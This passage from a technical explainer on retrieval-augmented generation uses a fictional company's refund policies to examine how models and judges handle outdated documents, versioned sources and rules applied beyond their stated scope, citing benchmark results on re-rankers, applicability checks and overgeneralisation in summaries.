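One remedy is to add the date to the score that decides which documents reach the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that scores each document as follows:

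$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{similarity}+\text{recency}}{2}+\frac{\text{replacement}}{10}.$$

Similarity compares the embeddings of the document and the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the document contains wording about one document replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Tarnholt's index runs from 2022 to 2026 and a customer asks about refunds. With some invented similarities, and no wording about replacement in any document, the scores are:

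| Document | Similarity | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy, 2022 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Refund policy, 2025 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| Warranty leaflet, 2026 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.81 |

The re-ranker now ranks the 2025 policy well above the 2022 one, but puts the warranty leaflet first because it is newer. If the 2025 policy stated that it replaced the 2022 policy, its score would rise to 0.875 and it would rank first.

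In the experiment, each index entry had one current document and two outdated ones. The re-ranker lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant, but the outdated documents still overturned 53% to 61% of correct answers.

The method also depends on accurate dates. Without dates, it reduced poisoning by 1 to 4 points in three cases and increased it slightly in the fourth. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document.

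Favouring recent documents can also make a search worse on questions whose answers don't change. An and colleagues tested TempRALM, an earlier method that adds a score for time to the score for relevance. It raised the ranking score from 62 to 78 on facts that change, but lowered it from 61 to 40 on questions with unchanging answers. They had given the passages for those questions random dates, so the loss would probably be smaller with real dates.

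Changing only the re-ranker's instructions worked better. A language model looked at examples of bad rankings, described what had gone wrong and rewrote the instructions. It also combined instructions that worked well on different kinds of question. One set of the new instructions scored 79 on questions about changing facts and 59 on questions about unchanging ones. Another scored 78 and 61, so its score on the unchanging questions did not drop.

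A re-ranker can only select documents that are in the index, so these methods won't help if nobody has uploaded the new policy. They can also rank the wrong policy first for a customer who ordered in December 2024.

### Searching within the right version

A system can instead work out which version applies and search only that one. Oh and colleagues tested a simple form of this on questions about an earlier date. Giving the model only the latest version that existed on that date raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points compared with giving it both versions. In Shams' invented archive, a re-ranker that checked each document's status and year put the right document first for 90% of questions, compared with 48% for the same search without the check. Corrupting the status and date information lowered the re-ranker's result to 55%.

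Stuhlmann and colleagues built a complete system around version information, called VersionRAG. It works as follows:

1. **Label the versions.** The system reads each document's title and version from its file name or text.
2. **Group and order them.** It links the versions of the same document from oldest to newest.
3. **Index the passages.** Each passage keeps the name and version of its document.
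4. **Record the changes.** The system compares neighbouring versions and has a language model describe what changed.
5. **Route the question.** A model decides whether the question is about one version's content, the list of versions or a change. For a question about content, the system then searches only the passages from the right version.

The fourth step is for questions that no single document answers. For example, a customer might ask when Tarnholt's refund period fell from 60 days to 30. The two policies might not mention the change, in which case the only way to find the answer is to compare them.

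The researchers tested the system on 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about UK laws that Parliament had amended. The table gives accuracy with GPT-5.4 mini.

| System | Software | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 40.5% | 24.5% |
| Version filter only | 85.5% | – |
| VersionRAG without recorded changes | 87.4% | 70.4% |
| VersionRAG | 94.4% | 74.8% |

Most of the gain comes from restricting the search to the right version, which needs only a version label on each passage and a model that can match the question to the right label. The recorded changes helped mainly on questions about changes that no document stated. Across four models, they raised accuracy on those software questions from 37–59% to 73–86%.

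Ordinary customer questions would probably benefit less than these totals suggest. The test questions are spread about evenly over six types, including lists of versions and two kinds of change, and ordinary RAG isn't designed for most of them. VersionRAG also expects a version and doesn't convert a date into one. Tarnholt's customers will say when they ordered a purifier, not which version of the policy they mean, so the system needs to link order dates to policy versions.

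### Writing the validity period into the policy

Validity fields provide that link. The heading of Tarnholt's old policy is currently "Refund policy, January 2022", which doesn't show when the policy ended or whether the date refers to the order, the delivery or the document itself. Suppose the new policy took effect on 1 January 2025. The two files could then carry these fields:

| Field | Old policy | New policy |
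|---|---|---|
| Applies to orders placed from | 1 January 2022 | 1 January 2025 |
| Applies to orders placed until | 31 December 2024 | No end date set |
| Replaces | – | Policy of January 2022 |
| Replaced by | Policy of January 2025 | – |

A search program can use the first two fields as a filter. It keeps document $d$ for an order placed on date $t$ only if

$$\text{start}_d\le t\le \text{end}_d ,$$

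and it treats a missing end date as later than any order. For an order from 12 December 2024, only the old policy passes, and the answer is 60 days. For one from March 2026, only the new policy passes, and the answer is 30 days. The filter needs the order date, so Tarnholt's website should add it to the question or ask the customer for it.

The model should see the same information in words. The old policy could begin:

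> Under this policy, customers have 60 days to return a purifier. It applies only to orders placed from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2024.

If the program splits the policy into passages, it should repeat the policy's first and last sentences at the start of each one. Otherwise a passage about refunds could lose its dates, just as the rule for Nordic hospitals could lose its heading.

The wording resembles the explicit end dates that let the two large models in Ahmed's test switch answers almost perfectly. The two small models often failed even with an end date, so a company that uses a small model should rely more on the filter. When there is no order date, the prompt can include both policies, and a good answer would give both periods and say which orders each covers.

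The fields work only if someone maintains them. Nobody could have entered an end date for the old policy in January 2022, because Tarnholt didn't yet know when it would replace it. Publishing a new policy therefore has to include editing the old file and indexing it again. (A rule can also be limited to certain places or customers, which dates don't capture.)

### Checking whether a cited document is still in force

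A company might also have a second model check each answer before the customer sees it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether such a model detects that an answer cites a replaced document. The study used RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, because their publisher's index records which ones have been replaced and by what.

For each of 48 cases in which a newer document replaced an older one, the researchers wrote an answer that cited the older document after it had been replaced. The judge saw the question, the answer, and the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned the replacement from the summaries. In some tests, the judge also saw a line from a record of replacements.

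With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a program that only looked up the document would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed the 24 old documents they had replaced as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
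|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and they usually approved the wrong answer without comment. The drop occurred again when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, although the two halves overlapped. Judges still caught far fewer errors than they did without a record when it listed these documents as "no replacement recorded", which was true, instead of "in force", which was false.

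It isn't clear why this happens. Trusting an official-looking record is reasonable if nothing suggests it has gaps. In an exploratory test, the judges could report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, so it had apparently detected many of the conflicts. The other judges rarely or never reported one.

A warning that the record was incomplete brought three of the judges back to about their original level, but it also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 correct answers citing documents that newer ones had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 and Gemini wrongly objected to none of these when given only the record, but to 8 and 6 respectively when also given the warning.

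Tarnholt's archive has the same kind of gap, because nobody has marked the 2022 policy as replaced. If a program filled every empty "Replaced by" field with "in force", a judge might approve the answer "60 days", which it would otherwise have questioned. Tarnholt should label files with an empty field as unchecked and, until they are checked, warn the judge that the record has gaps.

The judges were much better at spotting replacements when the two documents had nearly the same title. Without a record, they caught 29 to 33 of the 33 errors with similar titles, but only 2 to 13 of the 15 where the title had changed. Tarnholt's two refund policies have similar titles, so they belong to the easier group, provided the judge sees both. To find such pairs before a customer does, Tarnholt could list all files with similar titles and overlapping or missing validity dates, and ask the staff responsible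 for each policy which one applies.

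## How models apply a document's rule or finding beyond its scope

Tarnholt's system told a French school that it had 90 days to return a purifier. The school has only 30 days, because the 90-day memo covers only Nordic hospitals. Validity dates would not have prevented this error, since the memo is current.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Facts, Wrong Rule*, call this error rule-scope misapplication. They state the condition that a rule has to meet before it can decide an answer:

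$$\text{Applicable}(r,T)\iff\sigma(r)\ \text{covers}\ \text{scope}(T).$$

Here $r$ is a rule, $\sigma(r)$ is its scope as stated in the documents, and $T$ is the task, meaning the question and any constraints. The memo's scope is Nordic hospitals and the task is about a French school, so the memo doesn't apply.

In one example from real documentation, the Apache 2.0 licence covers most Android software, but patches to the Linux kernel are licensed under GPLv2. Given documents about the kernel patches, a model answered "GPLv2" when asked which licence covers most Android software. Removing those documents from the collection would only cause a different error, because they give the right answer to a question about kernel patches.

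### What the usual checks test

An answer based on the wrong rule can pass most of the checks that a company might run:

| Check on the answer "90 days" | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the memo genuine? | Yes |
| Was it in force on the date of the order? | Yes |
| Does it give a period of 90 days? | Yes |
| Does the cited sentence, "Customers may return goods within 90 days", support the answer? | Yes |
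| Does the memo cover a school in France? | No |

A citation checker could catch the error if it were given the whole memo and information about who was asking. But checkers often split an answer into separate claims and look for support for each one. The memo supports the claim "Tarnholt has a 90-day return period," which is true for some customers, so a checker may accept it even though the answer wrongly applies that period to this customer.

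### When splitting removes the condition

Splitting the memo into passages can separate the 90-day rule from its heading, "Nordic hospitals". How often this happens depends on the length of the passages and the distance between the condition and the rule. Suppose the program makes passages of $L$ tokens, each sharing $o$ tokens with the next. The stretch of text from the start of the condition to the end of the rule is $d$ tokens long. If the cuts fall at random and $d$ is between $o$ and $L$, the chance that no passage contains the whole stretch is

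$$\frac{d-o}{L-o}.$$

With $L=500$ and $d=200$, the chance that the condition and the rule are separated is 40% without overlap. An overlap of 50 tokens lowers it only to 33%, and one of 200 lowers it to zero. If the condition is on the first page and the rule is on the third, no ordinary overlap will keep them together.

The available measurements cover the general effect of splitting documents, not the loss of conditions. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) compares ways of splitting documents while keeping the search and the answering model the same. Its own method scored 68% for the completeness of the retrieved text, compared with 58% for a common default method. Correctness rose from about 70% to 78%, and the system answered 65 of 99 questions instead of 49. With the default method, the model abstained more often because the text was incomplete. When a rule is split from its condition, the rule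 still looks complete, so the model has no such reason to abstain.

Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found that chunk overlap brought no measurable benefit on Natural Questions, a public collection of questions people typed into a search engine. Most of those questions can be answered with a single fact, so a lost condition would rarely change the score. This makes the result weak evidence about policies and contracts.

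A company can measure the loss directly. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) records, before any search, whether each answer survives splitting. Tarnholt could do the same for restrictions by listing its special rules and counting the passages that contain a rule but not its restriction. Repeating the restriction in every passage, like the validity dates, would fix most of these cases.

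### Wrong answers with the scope in plain view

Models sometimes apply a rule too broadly even when its condition is stated next to it. Fan and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 240 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair came with the same documents, but the rule in those documents applied to only one of the questions.

The models correctly answered 84.7% of the questions the rule covered. On 70.8% of the questions it didn't cover, they gave the wrong answer that the rule would produce. That rate was only 1.9% when neutral text of the same length replaced the documents.

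The researchers wrote these documents to provoke the error, so 70.8% is not an estimate for an ordinary company archive. Stating the rule's scope more clearly, while keeping the facts and the number and order of documents the same, cut errors from 70.8% to 22.6%. In the 181 cases where reviewers confirmed that the documents were accurate and stated the rule's scope, the clearer wording cut errors from 72.3% to 24.8%.

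The scope was already visible in 95.4% of the prompts with the original wording. General measures, such as reminding the model about scope or having it check its work again, still left error rates of 49% to 62%. Merging or splitting the documents while keeping all their text in the prompt changed the error rate by less than 3 percentage points, so the error doesn't depend on where the documents are split.

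In most cases the models could recognise that the rule didn't apply. For each wrong answer, Fan and colleagues asked the same model directly whether the rule covered the question, and 76.2% of the time it correctly said no. Ahmed and colleagues similarly found Qwen labelling outdated documents as uncertain and then following them anyway. A model may therefore be able to judge a rule's scope without using that judgement when it answers.

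### Research findings that grow in a summary

Evidence also comes from ordinary documents. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that 10 models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They coded a summary's conclusion as generalised if it made at least one of three kinds of broad claim. The table gives a paraphrased example of each.

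| Kind of broad claim | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A statement about a whole group, without a number or "some" | Two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes on certain treatments | Dulaglutide is effective and safe for young people with type 2 diabetes |
| A past result in the present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more extra heartbeats | Caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase extra heartbeats |
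| A recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet for patients who already have heart disease | Doctors should consider the Mediterranean diet as a preferred approach for these patients |

The dulaglutide summary most closely resembles Tarnholt's memo. It leaves out the doses, the trial's length and the patients' other treatments, much as the answer to the school left out "Nordic hospitals".

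The main measure, the rate of overgeneralisation, is the increase in the share of texts with a generalised conclusion from the originals to the summaries. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had such a conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, a rate of 45%. The next table gives the rates for nine of the models on these abstracts. The researchers didn't try the second prompt on every model.

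| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 36% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 31% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 67% |
| Claude 2 | −1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | – |

ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Newer models were often worse than older ones from the same developer, although ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. The Claude models' rates also rose, but none differed significantly from those of the original abstracts.

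Asking for accuracy made most models generalise more, and across all the tests it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, lowered those odds by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for the medical digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. Press release writers might do worse than these specialists, since they have more reason to exaggerate.

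The coding detects broader wording, which doesn't establish that a claim is false. Some of the broader conclusions may be true, and changing the tense matters less than omitting a dose. Company policies are normally written in the present tense, so these rates don't apply to them directly. These rates do show that models drop limits from genuine documents that nobody wrote to mislead them.

### More recent models

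In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate scientific conclusions. Laypeople rated statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" as applying more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and the models' ratings were broader than the laypeople's.

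The researchers also asked the models and human participants how best to report a treatment's success in a study. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% for the human participants. Most people preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as did DeepSeek. These wording preferences don't show how often either model overgeneralises when writing summaries.

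The best evidence on the models of 2026 comes from the long research reports they write. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured "smoothing" in seven systems that search for documents and write a report with citations. Smoothing means drawing a conclusion stronger or broader than the cited evidence allows.

In their method, a model first extracts the report's main conclusions. Two agents then search the cited documents, one for evidence that supports each conclusion and the other for evidence that limits or contradicts it. Finally, a model compares each conclusion with this evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The table gives results for five of the systems on one of the four sets of research questions.

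| System | Conclusions with material smoothing (3 or more) | Conclusions with severe smoothing (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

This ranking differs from the one in the 2025 study, where Claude models stayed closest to the originals. Drawing a conclusion from many documents is a different task from summarising one abstract, so a company can't assume that a model good at one will be good at the other. Singha Roy and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. They found that reading the full documents can reduce smoothing.

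### Covering more cases, or sounding more certain

The smoothing score combines two faults. In the claim "This purifier may reduce pollen in bedrooms," changing "bedrooms" to "all rooms" widens the scope, while changing "may reduce" to "reduces" raises the certainty. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* by Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) includes both in its definition of overclaiming but measures only certainty. By that measure, science-tuned models sounded more assertive than general ones.

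In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acting as judges detect each kind of change. They made small edits to claims, and three people checked whether each edit made the claim go further than its evidence. Seven models then graded the original and edited versions. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it changed its verdict on at most 10% of harmless edits, such as reordered words.

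On average, the judges detected 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim's scope and 26.2% of those that raised its certainty. Every judge detected a larger share of the scope edits, though for one the difference was tiny. The table shows the results by type of edit.

| Edit | Researchers' category | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantity, such as "some" to "most" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to another field | Scope | 44.5% |
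| Turning one observation into a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Removing a condition | Certainty | 37.9% |
| Adding a word such as "substantially" | Certainty | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | Certainty | 21.0% |

Removing a condition is the edit most like the error with the memo. Chen and colleagues count it as raising certainty, but deleting "for Nordic hospitals" from a rule makes the rule cover more customers. Counting removed conditions as scope changes instead brings the averages to about 38% for scope and 22% for certainty, which increases the difference. The judges missed about 62% of the removed conditions.

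Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of all edits that should have changed its verdict, and larger models may do better. The edits were to scientific claims, so detection rates could differ for company rules. Still, a company that asks a cheap model whether an answer is "faithful to the source" shouldn't assume the model will detect a missing condition.

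Chen and colleagues also suggest that requests for accuracy backfired in the 2025 study because a model might respond by narrowing its claims but stating them more firmly, since hedges and conditions sound uncertain. They have not yet measured this effect.

### Asking whether the rule applies

Models often recognise that a rule does not apply when asked, so Fan and colleagues added a step that asks them. In the first call, the model works out what the user's question requires, lists the rules in the retrieved documents with their stated scopes, and judges whether each rule applies. In the second call, the model is instructed to write the answer using only the rules it judged applicable.

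They compared this with other checks that used the same documents and had the same limits on computation:

| Extra check | Wrong answers from an inapplicable rule | Correct answers where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 85.1% |
| Checking the facts | 65.1% | 81.6% |
| Judging the documents as a set | 40.1% | 76.1% |
| Checking that the answer fits the task | 31.2% | 79.5% |
| Applicability check | 16.4% | 82.1% |

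Checking the facts hardly helped, as expected when the facts are true. The applicability check prevented the most errors and lowered accuracy on legitimate questions by only 3 points, less than any other check in the table. It used two calls and about 5,000 tokens per question, compared with one call and 2,900 tokens for an unchecked answer.

The model's final answer also has to be restricted to the rules it judged applicable. When the model judged the rules without this restriction, errors fell only to 52.7%.

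*Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) tested a related method on real rulebooks. The system turns a document into rules that each pair a condition with an action, and a model decides separately for each rule whether the case meets its condition. Only the actions of the matching rules go into the final prompt. This replaces the usual search, which can miss the governing rule when that rule shares few words with the case.

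One test used 107 Wikipedia sentences that editors had reported for breaking the site's neutrality policy. DeepSeek-V4 fixed 68.2% of them with the matched rules, compared with 60.8% with the best ordinary search. On questions about single player transactions under the National Basketball Association's labour agreement, it scored 65.6% with the matched rules and 55.7% with the best ordinary search. But its overall score on the basketball questions was 44.2%, barely above the 42.9% it scored with no rules, because many questions required combining several rules.

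### The check on Tarnholt's three rules

Suppose the French school ordered its purifier in March 2026. Tarnholt's system would collect the order date, the type of customer and the country, then compare them with each rule:

| Rule | Stated scope | Facts of the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Orders from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2024 | Ordered in March 2026 | Does not apply |
| 30 days | Orders from 1 January 2025, all customers without a special rule | Ordered in March 2026, no special rule applies | Applies |
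| 90 days | Hospitals in the Nordic countries | School in France | Does not apply |

Only the 30-day rule remains, so the model answers "30 days". It could add that the 90-day period is for Nordic hospitals, in case someone at the school has heard of it.

The check can fail at every step. Fan and colleagues examined 160 errors that had got past theirs and looked for the earliest mistake in each:

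- **Finding the rule and its scope (26.3%).** If splitting has removed the memo's heading, the model may record the scope as "customers". The French school then passes the check.
- **Judging whether the rule applies (24.4%).** The memo doesn't define "hospital", so the model has to guess whether a Danish dental clinic counts. Tarnholt should allow the verdict "unknown" and send such questions to staff.
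- **Following the verdict (21.9%).** The memo is still in the prompt, and the model may answer "90 days" despite the verdict. Removing the rejected passages would prevent this, but a mistaken rejection would then be harder to correct.
- **Understanding the task (19.4%).** The school may ask only "How long do we have to return a purifier?" The system then has to get the missing details from the order or ask for them.

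Rules can also conflict when both apply to the same case. For a hospital in Norway, the 2025 policy gives a return period of 30 days and the memo gives 90. The table gets this right only because it states that special rules override the general policy. If Tarnholt's real policy doesn't include that statement, the model has no basis for determining which rule takes priority, so the memo should state that it replaces the general return period for Nordic hospitals.

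Much of this work doesn't need a language model on every question. When Fan and colleagues replaced the model's interpretation of the task, its list of rules and its verdicts with labels that reviewers had checked, errors fell from 16.4% to 5.4%. Tarnholt has only a few special rules, so its staff could record the customer types and countries each rule covers in fields next to the validity dates. An ordinary program could then compare those fields with the order and leave unclear cases to staff.

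Tarnholt would still need to test for both kinds of mistake. Fan's check wrongly flagged 7.9% of legitimate uses, and a similar mistake at Tarnholt would deny a Norwegian hospital its 90 days. For each special rule, the test could pair a customer the rule covers with one just outside it, such as a hospital and a school in Norway, or a hospital in Sweden and one in Germany. If the system gives both customers in a pair the same answer, it is either applying the rule too widely or failing to apply it at all.
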